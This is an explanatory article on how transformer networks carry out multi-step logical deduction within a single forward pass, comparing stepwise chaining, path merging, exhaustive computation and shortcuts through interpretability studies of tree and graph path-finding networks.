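# Stepwise Chaining and Parallel Computation in Transformer Deduction

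## The competing explanations of how a transformer deduces

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. If a prompt states facts and if-then rules and asks whether a conclusion follows, a transformer can often answer in a single word, without writing out the intermediate steps. Researchers have offered four main explanations of how it does this. The network may work through the proof one inference at a time as the input passes through its layers. It may build short pieces of the proof in parallel and join them. It may derive everything the premises allow, regardless of the question. Or it may rely on surface features of the prompt that correlate with the right answer, without doing any inference.

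Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trace the subject to experiments in 2020 and 2021 in which transformers handled proofs longer than any in their training data. Later work found that such models often relied on features specific to their training data, and that they failed on problems from other sources. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of how the network reached it, since it is consistent with all four explanations.

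### Facts, rules and proofs

The logic in these experiments is very simple. A fact is a statement that the prompt presents as true. A rule has one or more premises and a single conclusion, as in "if A then B" (written A→B) or "if C and G then J" (written C∧G→J). Everyday sentences can also express rules. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Rough, cold people are blue", a rule with two premises, which means that if a person is rough and cold, then that person is blue. The query is the statement whose truth is in question. Under Vompa and Tammet's recursive definition, a query is provable if it is a stated fact or the conclusion of a rule whose premises are all provable.

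Take the following problem, which is small enough to work by hand.

- Facts: A, F
- Rules: A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, F→G, G→H, C∧G→J, K→E
- Query: E

The premise graph is the whole network of two facts and eight rules in the prompt. It exists before any inference begins.

Forward chaining applies the rules to the known facts in rounds, adding each round's conclusions to the known facts. The first round applies A→B and F→G, which yield B and G. The second round yields C and H. The third yields D from C→D, and J from C∧G→J, since C and G are now both known. The fourth yields E. A fifth round would add nothing, because the only unused rule is K→E and nothing establishes K. The closure of the premises is the set of everything derivable from them, here A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H and J.

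Only part of this work is needed to answer the query. The proof tree of E consists of the fact A and the four rules that lead from A through B, C and D to E. It has a single branch, whereas a proof of J would fork into two, one running back to A and the other to F. G, H and J are query-irrelevant facts because they follow from the premises but the proof of E does not use them.

Backward chaining starts from the conclusion, E. Two rules conclude E, so E holds if either D or K holds. No fact or rule supports K, so that branch fails. D needs C, C needs B, and B needs A, which is a fact, so E holds. The search never reaches F, G, H or J, and Kazemi and colleagues favour backward chaining for that reason. A forward search has to pick its next inference from all the available combinations of facts and rules and has no natural stopping point, whereas a backward search stops when it has no subgoals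 left.

The logical depth of a problem is the number of rounds that forward chaining needs. It is four for the query E and would be three for J. For an unprovable query, Vompa and Tammet count the rounds until the derivable facts run out, because only then is it certain that nothing proves the query. This gives the query K a depth of four.

When every rule has exactly one premise, deduction is equivalent to reachability in a directed graph, the problem of whether one point can be reached from another by following arrows. Each statement is a point (a vertex), and each rule is an arrow (an edge) from its premise to its conclusion. If a path leads from a fact to the query, applying the rules along that path proves the query. Conversely, any proof is a path, because each rule starts where the previous one ended. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) uses this equivalence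 to translate between deduction problems and graph problems. One of its examples includes the rules that if Alice is a mammal, she is warm-blooded, that if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver, and that if she is a mammal, she has fur. Given that Alice is a mammal, the task is to find the next step towards proving that she can shiver. In the graph, that step is the next vertex on the path from "mammal" to "can shiver".

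The equivalence no longer holds once a rule has two premises. In the example above, C∧G→J adds arrows from C to J and from G to J, so there is a path from F to J, but F alone does not prove J. If the fact A were removed from the prompt, C would no longer follow and J would become unprovable, yet the path from F to J would remain. Results on graph connectivity therefore apply directly to chains of one-premise rules, but extending them to rules with more premises requires further argument.

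### What happens between the prompt and the answer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two operations in each layer. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. At each position, an attention head scores how well a vector computed there matches a vector computed at each position it can read from, then brings over a mixture of information weighted by those scores. The second, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

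Neither operation overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to the existing vector, so that for token i at layer ℓ

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ),

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the feed-forward network. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own: layers write into it, later layers read from it, and what one layer has written stays until another removes it. Multi-step deduction inside the network depends on this. If the second layer writes into some position that C holds, the third layer can read that and go on to D.

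In most language models, a causal mask lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions, so the order of the premises matters. If the prompt lists B→C before A→B, the positions that hold B→C can never receive anything from A→B, and the network can combine the two only at the positions that hold A→B or at later ones. Saparov and colleagues remove the mask entirely, and Vompa and Tammet remove it only within the statement of the problem. Either change lets every premise read every other, so their results come from networks whose attention is less restricted than an ordinary language model's.

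A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it ends in the prediction of a single token. To produce a longer text, the model appends that token to the input and runs again. It can therefore carry out a deduction in two ways. It can write down the intermediate conclusions, a practice known as chain of thought, and read them back in later passes, or it can complete the deduction within one pass and output only the answer. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, call the first horizontal reasoning, because it runs along the text, and the second vertical reasoning, because it runs up through the layers. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of the field by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), calls them explicit and implicit reasoning.

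The practical difference is that a written chain can continue for as long as there is room for text, while a forward pass has only as many successive stages as the network has layers. A longer prompt adds positions that are processed in parallel, but no extra stages.

A model that writes its steps down must still do some of the work internally. Suppose it has written that A gives B and B gives C, and has also established G. Three rules now apply, C→D, C∧G→J and G→H, and only the first leads to E. To choose that rule because it leads to E, the model must look ahead from D to E within a forward pass, before it writes the next token. Saparov and colleagues make this point about search in general. To avoid wrong turns, a model that writes step by step must, in the worst case, search ahead at every step.

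### How researchers look inside

Three methods supply most of the evidence about these hidden computations.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether C is provable, from the network's activations (its internal vectors) at a chosen layer and position. If the probe succeeds, the information is present there, though Maltoni and Ferrara note the common criticism that probes reveal correlations, not causes.

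In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on one prompt, replaces a chosen activation with its value from a different prompt, and measures how much the output changes. If a vector carries the conclusion C, replacing it with its value from a prompt where C does not follow should make the network less likely to answer that E follows.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a method of the same name for testing a complete hypothesis about how a network produces some behaviour. The experimenter replaces activations with ones from other inputs in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, then checks whether the network still performs as well as before.

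### What each explanation predicts

Under stepwise chaining, each layer extends the proof of E by one inference. In the forward version, the network derives B, then C, then D, then E. In the backward version, it starts from E, works back through D, C and B to A, and stops because A is a fact. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found the backward version in a small network that looks for paths in trees, and called the attention heads responsible for it "deduction heads". Each vertex in a tree has only one parent, so there is only one way back. The present example is harder for backward chaining because two rules lead to E, so the network must either pick the right one or keep track of both.

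Path merging joins chains that the network has already computed. Vompa and Tammet work through almost exactly this case. The first pass over the premises combines neighbouring rules and yields A→C, B→D and C→E. The second combines A→C with C→E to yield A→E, which answers the query when combined with the fact A. Two passes cover four inferences, and a third would cover eight. This doubling makes the idea attractive for a network with few layers. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) puts the maximum number of steps for L attention layers between the order of 2^(L−1) and 3^(L−1).

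Merging also leaves different intermediate results. Joining A→B to B→C produces the rule A→C but, as Vompa and Tammet point out, does not make B provable. A network could therefore answer correctly about E without ever marking B or D as true. Whether it records these intermediate vertices depends on the version of the algorithm. In the version Saparov and colleagues propose, each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from it, and merging takes the union of two such sets. Vertex A starts with {A, B} and adds C from vertex B, while vertex C's set grows to include D and E. At the next layer, A adds C's set and has every vertex up to E, with B still recorded as reachable from A.

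With exhaustive computation, the query does not affect what the network derives. After four rounds the network holds the entire closure, including G, H and J, and only has to check whether E is in it. Kazemi and colleagues observe that this is wasteful for a program that calls a language model once for every inference. Within a single forward pass, however, every layer applies the same operations at every position anyway. A network that derives G while it derives B therefore needs no additional layer, though it does need room in its vectors to store the result.

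A shortcut, finally, is a feature or procedure that predicts the answer on the training data without being valid in general. In one set of randomly generated problems, Vompa and Tammet measured a correlation of 0.43 between the number of times the queried statement occurs and whether it is provable. A network that had picked up on this could answer yes in the present example because E appears as the conclusion of two rules. Remove the rule A→B and E no longer follows, but the count stays the same, and so would the network's answer. (Some authors also apply the word shortcut to parallel methods, since these avoid going through the steps in sequence. Path merging is a sound way to find a proof, so it is not a shortcut in the sense used here.)

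The table compares the predictions. A stage is roughly a layer. Real networks first use some layers to put together the parts of each rule, so the count starts after those layers.

| Explanation | After one stage | After two stages | E is settled | G, H and J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise chaining, forward | B | C | at the fourth stage | not derived |
| Stepwise chaining, backward | E needs D (or K) | D needs C | at the fourth stage, on reaching A | not derived |
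| Path merging | A→C and C→E (also B→D) | A→E | at the second stage | not derived, if merging keeps to the proof |
| Exhaustive computation | B and G | C and H | at the fourth stage, or the second with merging | derived |
| Shortcut | no inference | no inference | at any stage | not derived |

Some of these predictions are easy to tell apart in principle. A network that gets E right with only two stages available cannot be chaining one step at a time, although it may be merging paths or using a shortcut. Removing A→B exposes a shortcut based on counting but does not rule out the other candidates. Forward and backward chaining take equally long, but the early layers of a forward chainer contain the information that B is true, while those of a backward chainer contain the information that D would be enough.

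### Direction, order and coverage

These explanations are compatible, and a single network can combine several. The network that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed chains backward from the goal when the goal is close. When the goal is further away, the network also chains backward from other points in the tree, stores the resulting pieces at separate token positions, and merges them at the end. If that is not enough, it uses a rule of thumb that favours children of the current vertex that are not dead ends. Vompa and Tammet also found signs of more than one method in the same trained network. The timing was consistent with path merging on one-premise rules and forward chaining on three-premise rules.

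A network can work in parallel without deriving everything. The Brinkmann network, for example, follows several chains at once, but only from selected subgoals. In the running example, a network could compute A→C at one position and C→E at another in the same layer without involving F. A procedure could also be exhaustive without working in parallel. If it derived B, G, C, H, D, J and E one after another, it would need seven stages, whereas forward chaining in rounds needs four.

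Three separate questions apply to any network: whether it works from the facts or from the query (direction), whether it extends a chain one link at a time or joins longer pieces (order), and how much it derives beyond what the proof requires (coverage). Systems that call a language model repeatedly show that the answer to one does not determine the others. Kazemi and colleagues describe two earlier systems that reason forward. One derives every conclusion it can before it looks at the goal, while the other uses the goal to guide its choice of facts and rules. Their own system reasons backward. The algorithm that Saparov and colleagues propose merges at every vertex and can work in either direction, because each vertex may store the vertices reachable from it or those that can reach it.

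Experiments often bear on only one of the three. Suppose a probe on a middle layer detects C when the query is E. C belongs to both the proof of E and the closure, so this result is not evidence about coverage. Detecting H would be more informative about coverage, because no proof of E uses H, but it would not show whether the network had gone from F to G to H or had first merged F→G with G→H.

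## Following a chain one step per layer

The most detailed evidence for stepwise chaining comes from Brinkmann and colleagues' analysis of a small path-finding network. The task is simple enough that they could propose what each layer does and then test the proposal by intervening on the network.

### The task

Each problem is a binary tree with 16 vertices. Every vertex has exactly one parent, except the root, which has none, and no vertex has more than two children. Vertices without children are leaves. The prompt lists the 15 edges, names one leaf as the goal, and ends with the root. The network then has to write out the path from the root to the goal. In logical terms, the root is a fact, the edges are one-premise rules, and the path is the proof.

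To turn the running example into a tree, we can drop K→E because it gives E a second parent, drop C∧G→J because it has two premises, and add A→F because nothing connects A to F. The root A then has two branches, A→B→C→D→E and A→F→G→H. With E as the goal, the correct output is B, C, D, E.

The first token is the hardest because two edges leave A, and neither A→B nor A→F alone shows which one leads to E. The network has to choose between them in one forward pass, before it writes anything. Working backward from E avoids this choice.

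The network has about 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 random trees, with the edges in shuffled order. They report that it got 99.7% of paths exactly right on 15,000 unseen trees. The training set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible trees, so memorisation cannot explain this accuracy.

Maltoni and Ferrara later repeated the experiment with the original code and data and found two flaws. The code computed accuracy token by token, which is more lenient than requiring the whole path to be right. The vertex numbering in the generated trees also revealed information about the path to the goal. Away from that path, a child always had a higher number than its parent, so an edge such as 9→4 revealed that vertex 9 was on the path. After fixing both flaws, they still reached 99.9% accuracy on complete paths,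 and they report that the backward-chaining findings held. They inspected the network only passively, for example by reading its attention patterns, so the causal evidence still comes from the original study.

### Climbing the tree

Each edge takes up two tokens, its source and its target. In a preparatory step, the attention head in layer 1 copies the source onto the target, so the position of E in the edge D→E then contains both D and E. The head uses only position to do this, with each target token attending to the token just before it. At the last position of the prompt, which holds the root A, the same head copies in the goal E.

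From the second layer on, the heads work as deduction heads. These resemble induction heads, which are common in language models and continue repeated patterns. If A B occurred earlier and A occurs again, an induction head supplies B. A deduction head instead starts from B, finds the earlier pair A B, and supplies A. Layer 1 has already put both ends of each edge at one position, so the head can match on the target and copy the source.

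In the example, the last position fills up as follows.

| Layer | Edge matched | Added to the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | E, the goal |
| 2 | D→E | D |
| 3 | C→D | C |
| 4 | B→C | B |
| 5 | A→B | A |
| 6 | none | nothing further needed |

The climb has now reached A, where the path starts, and the network outputs B, the vertex it found just before A. F, G and H play no part in this. B then becomes the last token of the input and the network runs again. It copies the goal to the new last position and climbs from E again, this time only to B. The network therefore derives each token of the written path anew.

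Layer 1 does the setup, so a network with L layers has L−1 left for climbing, and a six-layer network can climb at most five edges. The network also has to stop when it reaches the root. Brinkmann and colleagues observed that when the root is four edges from the goal, the head in layer 6 does not act as a deduction head. Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) had earlier studied a network with the same layout in *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, and suggested that the feed-forward networks detect the arrival. They based this on attention patterns, in which positions attend to themselves once the climb is over, and did not test it further.

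### Testing the climb

Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed the first step with probes. They trained a probe on 8,000 examples to identify an edge using the vector at its target token, then tested it on another 8,000 using the F1 score, which penalises both false detections and misses and has a maximum of 1. The score rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it. At the source token it rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, as expected, because the source comes first and the causal mask prevents it from attending to the target. The score of a similar probe for the goal, at the positions where the network writes the path, rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

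High probe scores don't show whether the network uses the information. Activation patching by Sheshadri and colleagues suggests that it does. They ran their network on the same tree with two different goals and swapped activations between the runs. Replacing the vector at the goal's position had a large effect before the first layer and very little after it. This fits the account, because by then the first layer has copied the goal to where it is needed.

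The main test of the climb itself is causal scrubbing. According to the hypothesis, the head in layer ℓ adds exactly one thing to the last position, the vertex ℓ−1 edges above the goal. In layer 3 of the example, that vertex is C. Now take a second tree in which C is again two edges above the goal, but the goal and the rest of the tree are different. If the hypothesis is right, the output of the layer-3 head can be moved from one tree to the other without harm. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for every head and computed

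(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where each L is a loss, a measure of prediction error. The three losses are those of the network after the swap, of uniform guessing, and of the intact network. A result of 100% means that the swap did no damage, 0% means that the network is no better than guessing, and a negative value means that it is worse.

The result was close to 100% for every head on paths of up to five edges. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give. If the layer-3 head were also passing on something else that mattered, such as the layout of the other branch, the swap would have removed it and the predictions would have been less accurate.

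On longer paths, the first four layers still passed the test, but the last two, layers 5 and 6, failed. After swaps in those two layers, the network made confident wrong predictions. Their heads must therefore be doing something other than climbing when the goal is far away. The test also covers only the last position, so it cannot rule out other computation elsewhere in the prompt.

### When the layers run out

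A tree with 16 vertices can contain a path of 15 edges, three times what the climb can cover. Brinkmann and colleagues found that for distant goals, the network also chains backward at other positions, which they call register tokens and which serve as working memory. These are tokens with no useful content, such as commas, or tokens whose content layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. Each one starts at some vertex as a subgoal and climbs one edge per layer, while the last position climbs from the real goal. In the final layers, the last position reads the register tokens and joins their chains to its own.

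The running example is too short to need this in a six-layer network, but it can illustrate the idea. Suppose the network had room for only two climbing steps. The last position would climb from E to D and C, while a register token that started from C would climb to B and A. Both chains contain C, so one more layer could join them and cover two edges at once. If the register token had started from H instead, it would have reached G and F, which do not connect to anything on the path to E, so its chain would not have helped.

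The network selects its subgoals without information about the goal, because the register tokens come before the goal in the prompt and the causal mask prevents them from attending to it. Across 1,000 trees, Brinkmann and colleagues found that each register position tends to select a particular vertex. Position 36, for example, selects vertex 6 most of the time, but selects another if vertex 6 has not yet appeared in the prompt or is a leaf. Vertex numbers are arbitrary labels, so in effect the network prepares chains from a few random points in the tree, some of which will lie on the path to the goal.

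Two experiments support this account. In the first, a probe read the expected chains from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 92.82%. In the second, the researchers replaced the vectors at the register tokens, again after layer 4, with those from a different tree and measured the change in the logits, the scores from which the network picks its next token. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a large effect beyond five. This is where the simple climb should run out, and the agreement would be hard to explain if the register tokens stored something unrelated to path length.

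How the network joins the chains is less clear. Patching replaces everything at a position, so it shows that the register tokens matter but does not isolate the chain within them. Maltoni and Ferrara note that the exact merging circuit remains unexplained, even after their replication. The merging differs from the doubling scheme because the chains grow by only one edge per layer and are joined at the end.

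### Avoiding dead ends

Replacing the register tokens did not account for the whole prediction on long paths. Part of the remainder comes from a simple rule of thumb, a one-step lookahead that favours children of the current vertex that have children of their own. The heads in layers 5 and 6 carry it out. They attend to every edge except those that leave the current vertex, and their output has three effects:

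- each of these edges lowers the score of its target;
- each of these edges raises the score of its source;
- each vertex already on the written path has its score lowered.

In the example, with the network at A, the heads skip A→B and A→F and attend to the other five edges. Suppose each effect is worth one point. C, D and G each gain a point as a source and lose one as a target, so they end at zero. E and H are only ever targets and end at −1. B and F are sources, and the heads skip their incoming edges, so both end at +1. The rule picks out the two legal moves but gives them the same score, because neither is a dead end. If F had no children, it would score zero and B would score higher.

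Avoiding leaves works well on exactly the paths where the rule is needed. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 vertices, which leaves only two for side branches. A wrong turn therefore usually leads straight to a leaf, so avoiding leaves is nearly as accurate as working out the full path. In larger trees, where side branches could be long, the same rule would fail much more often.

Probes place this mechanism late in the network. In the published version of their paper, Brinkmann and colleagues report that probes identified the current vertex's children with F1 scores of 0% after layer 4, 47.88% after layer 5 and 98.20% after layer 6. For identifying which of those children are leaves, the scores were 0%, 49.71% and 95.76%.

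They also repeated the causal scrubbing test, this time leaving intact whatever the last two heads read from the register tokens and the edge targets. The network then kept most of its performance at all path lengths. This shows that the climb, together with what comes through those positions, is enough to explain the predictions. The test does not separate the lookahead from the merging, because it leaves both intact, and it would do the same for any unknown mechanism that uses the same positions.

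### Why the network needs its layers

The number of layers the network needs depends on the order in which it writes its answer. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a network with two layers and no feed-forward parts on the same trees. It reached 99.7% after two passes through the training data when it wrote the path from leaf to root, but only 54% after 50 passes when it wrote the path from root to leaf. Each step from leaf to root requires finding only one parent, and the network can read the previous step from its own output.

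Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that, in a simplified setting, training can teach a single-layer transformer to write the path from the goal to the root and then write it again in reverse. One attention head finds the next vertex, and a second tracks whether the network has reached the root and should reverse direction. Written steps can thus take the place of layers, and the six-layer network needs its depth because it must start its answer at the root without first writing any intermediate steps.

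Training may not find the method even when a network has enough layers. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained an eight-layer network with one head per layer on star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central vertex. Given the end of one branch, the network had to name that branch's first vertex. It learned this for most graphs with three-vertex branches but failed when branches had four or more vertices, although eight layers should be more than enough to trace such a short branch.

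A likely reason is that each network saw only one branch length in training and was scored only on its final answer, so it had no easier cases to learn from first. The tree task includes easier cases automatically. Maltoni and Ferrara found that their six-layer network first learned to predict the vertices close to the goal and to solve short paths, and learned the rest later. Once a network has learned to climb one edge, it only needs to repeat that operation to solve longer paths.

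Where the star-graph network succeeded, it seems to have used a similar method. On graphs with three or more branches, it concentrated its attention on the edges between the target and the centre, in backward order. Where it failed, it spread its attention almost evenly over the branches. With ten branches of four vertices, for instance, the correct branch received 10% of the attention. Xu and colleagues did not intervene on these patterns, so this is weaker evidence than the scrubbing results. Transformers can also learn methods other than climbing for such tasks. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a network that finds shortest paths using distances between learned vectors, and contrasts this method with the layer-by-layer procedure in trees.

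### How far the interpretation holds

The evidence for the climb is strong, but the probe evidence about the register tokens has a weakness. To train their probe, Brinkmann and colleagues had to label each register token with the chain it should contain, and they took these labels from the network's own attention patterns. If a register token attended to the edge B→C and then to A→B, they labelled it with the chain from A to C. The probe's score of 92.82% therefore shows that the vectors agree with the attention patterns, but it does not independently confirm that attention patterns were the right way to determine the chains. The labels would also miss any chain that reached the token by another route. The patching result does not depend on these labels, so it is better evidence that register tokens matter.

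The order of the edges is a more serious restriction. The network trained on shuffled lists, but the analysis covers only backward lists, which start with the leaves and end at the root. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that edges can also chain among themselves. In one of their trees, the target token of 14→10 attended first to the edge 7→14 and in the next layer to 8→7, which gave it information about its ancestors. This works only if the earlier edges of the path come earlier in the prompt. In a backward list they always come later, so the causal mask blocks this kind of chaining. The published circuit thus describes the network only when one form of parallel work is unavailable. On an ordinary shuffled prompt, the network may well do more in parallel and rely less on the climb at the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues made only preliminary observations of other orders, which suggested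 similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

Trees also remove much of what makes deduction difficult. Every goal has exactly one path, so the network never has to choose between edges like D→E and K→E in the original example, or recognise that a goal is out of reach. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a second network, with four heads per layer, on graphs in which several paths can lead to the same goal. Its first three layers contained heads that seemed to step back from the goal in the same way, but other heads attended forward along the edges. The evidence for this consists of attention patterns, and nobody has tested a complete account of that network the way causal scrubbing tested the climb in trees.

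Goal-directed chaining accounts for the tree network's predictions on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the network also uses parallel merging and a heuristic. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that transformers may generally tend towards such parallel strategies. A single small network cannot establish that, but it does show that a transformer can chain step by step on short problems and also use quite different methods on longer ones.

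## Merging paths at every vertex

In the tree network, joining separate chains is a fallback for distant goals. Saparov and colleagues trained a transformer that appears to use joining as its main method, even when the goal is close. They propose that the network builds up a set of reachable vertices for every vertex in the graph at once, and that each layer can double how far those sets extend. They first posted the work in December 2024 and published it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025.

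### The task and its difficulty

Each problem is a directed acyclic graph, in which following the arrows never leads back to an earlier vertex. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names a start vertex and a goal. The model outputs a single token, the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. The goal is always reachable, so the model never has to recognise that a proof is impossible. If several paths lead to the goal, the next vertex on any of them counts as correct.

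The tree version of the running example also works here, with K→E restored because a vertex may now have more than one parent. If A is the start and E is the goal, the correct output is B and the wrong alternative is F.

The distance to the goal is a poor measure of how hard this choice is. If A→B were the only edge leaving A, the answer would be B however far away E was. Saparov and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by the lookahead,

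L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|),

where P is the path from the start to the goal, the Sᵢ are the other paths that leave the start and do not touch P again, and |·| counts edges. In the example, P has four edges and the wrong path A→F→G→H has three, so the lookahead is three. A search that has gone three steps has exhausted the wrong branch and can choose B without having reached E.

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) restate the lookahead in terms of breadth-first search, which explores the vertices one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on. The lookahead is the number of search rounds before only one choice of next vertex remains. An unbranched chain has a lookahead of one, whatever its length.

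### Three kinds of training graph

Saparov and colleagues trained the same network on three kinds of graph and found that the choice mattered a great deal.

The "naive" graphs are close to purely random. The generator places the vertices in a line and gives each vertex one to four parents, most often one, from the earlier vertices. Nearly all of these graphs have a lookahead of one or two, and lookaheads above six almost never occur.

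The "star" graphs, like those Xu and colleagues used, have the start at the centre and the goal at the end of one branch.

The "balanced" graphs train the network equally on every lookahead and remove easy clues. For a chosen lookahead L, the generator builds a chain of L edges from the start to the goal and attaches wrong branches of about the same length to the start. With only these edges, the start would be the only vertex without an incoming edge, and every other vertex would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain that leads into the start, plus extra vertices with varying numbers of parents and children. It then renumbers all the vertices at random.

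The network has six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask. Its input holds up to 128 tokens, enough for graphs of 41 vertices and a lookahead of 20. Each version trained on 883 million examples generated during training. The table gives the proportion of correct answers on unseen graphs.

| Training graphs | Naive graphs | Star graphs | Balanced, lookahead 4 | Balanced, lookahead 5 | Balanced, lookahead 14 | Balanced, lookahead 17 |
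|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Star | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Balanced | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

The network trained on naive graphs scored almost perfectly on other naive graphs but failed on balanced graphs once the lookahead reached five. Only fully balanced training produced a network that did well in every test.

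The last row tests generalisation. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 still scored 0.99 at 13 and 0.96 at 14, but its score then fell to 0.84 at 15, 0.67 at 16 and 0.53 at 17. The score at 17 is little better than chance, because from a lookahead of 14 upwards a 41-vertex graph has room for only one wrong branch of full length, and guessing between the branches would be right about half the time.

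### How the sets grow

If R(v) is the set of reachable vertices stored at vertex v, the proposed algorithm works like this in simplified form:

```
for every vertex v:
    R(v) = v itself and every vertex that an edge from v points to

once per layer, for every vertex v at the same time:
    for each vertex u at the far edge of R(v):
        add R(u), as it stood before this layer, to R(v)

answer: a child of the start whose set contains the goal
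```

Attention carries out the middle step. The position for v has to find the position for u and copy its contents. The head can do this by looking for a position whose set overlaps with its own, or by using the order of tokens in the prompt to find a vertex one step beyond its set. (Saparov and colleagues describe copying from one such vertex. The version here copies from all of them, which lets A follow both of its branches, and the last line is the simplest way to turn the sets into an answer.)

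On the running example, the sets develop as follows.

| Vertex | From the edges alone | After one merge | After two merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, F | A, B, C, F, G | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
| B | B, C | B, C, D | B, C, D, E |
| C | C, D | C, D, E | C, D, E |
| D | D, E | D, E | D, E |
| F | F, G | F, G, H | F, G, H |
| G | G, H | G, H | G, H |
| K | K, E | K, E | K, E |

After two merges, B's set contains E and F's does not, so the answer is B. In the second merge, A gains both D and E by reading from C, whose set had grown in the first merge. If every set extends d edges, the farthest vertex in a set has its own set that extends another d edges, so merging the two covers 2d edges. Sets that start with single edges therefore cover 2^m edges after m merges. If the first layer of a six-layer network reads the edges and the other five merge, the network can cover 32 edges, compared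 with five for the climb in the tree network.

Theoretical work confirms that transformers can do this kind of doubling. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) constructs a network that marks two vertices as connected whenever some midpoint connects to both, using two layers per doubling. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a network with k ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) edges while it writes out a search, which is nine edges for six layers. A single layer can also more than double the distance. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), simplified one-layer networks learned a general method for graphs with vertices up to three edges apart, but struggled when training included distances of four. Such constructions show what a transformer can compute, but Saparov and colleagues had to look inside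 their network to find out what training had produced.

### Recovering the computation

Their method reconstructs a computation graph for one prompt at a time. The graph shows which positions pass information to which others at each layer, and each link is an attention operation in which one position reads from another. The method has four steps.

1. Find the operations that matter in the last layer. The researchers set an attention weight to zero, or raise it to the largest value in its row, and check whether the score of the network's answer drops by more than a threshold. They raise weights as well as removing them because a position sometimes attends to every token except one, and the gap carries the information.
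2. Find the operations in earlier layers that affect either the answer or the important operations in the last layer.
3. Work out what each of these operations depends on. The researchers replace one vertex number with an unused one, or blank out the position information of one token, and measure how much the match between the two positions changes. Suppose A's position reads from C's position, and renaming C on A's side weakens the match. Then A's vector must contain information about C.
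4. Rebuild the computation from the prompt upwards. At first, each position contains only its own token and place in the prompt. An operation counts as explainable if both positions already contain everything it depends on, and the reading position then contains those features too. The method finally discards every operation that has no explainable route to the answer.

Saparov and colleagues then keep only merges and copies from vertices reachable from the start or the goal. They count an example as explained by path merging if, for every vertex on the path from the start to the goal, an unbroken series of merges carries information from that vertex's token to the last position of the prompt.

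In the network with full balanced training, this held for between 92% and 99% of examples, depending on the lookahead. In an untrained network, it held for at most 5%, and for none at lookaheads above one, so the method does not find merging in every transformer.

Saparov and colleagues also checked how often a merge was "maximal", meaning that it joined the largest sets available at that layer. In the fully balanced network, between 69% and 86% of merges were maximal, so the network does not double its reach every time. They point out that it doesn't need to, since it has more layers than are necessary for the largest lookahead that fits in its input.

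### How much the recovered merges explain

A network can meet the criterion and still give the wrong answer, as comparing the rates with the accuracy of the same networks shows.

| Training graphs | Lookahead | Correct answers | Examples explained | Maximal merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Naive | 5 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Balanced | 17 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
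| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 17 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

At a lookahead of five, the network trained on naive graphs answers about three-quarters of examples incorrectly, yet 88% of examples count as explained. It must therefore meet the criterion but answer incorrectly on well over half of all examples. This is possible because the criterion requires only that information about the right vertices reach the last position through merges, not that the network then use it to pick the right branch.

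Saparov and colleagues say the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 fails on longer searches because some of its merges are not maximal, which leaves its sets too small. That may be part of the reason. But at a lookahead of 17, its share of maximal merges is 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the network that answers almost perfectly, and that difference seems too small to explain the whole gap in accuracy.

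The evidence is also weaker than the causal scrubbing results for the tree network. Saparov and colleagues disturb operations one at a time, which shows that particular merges matter. They do not run the network with only the recovered merges to test whether they are sufficient. They acknowledge that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside merging on some examples.

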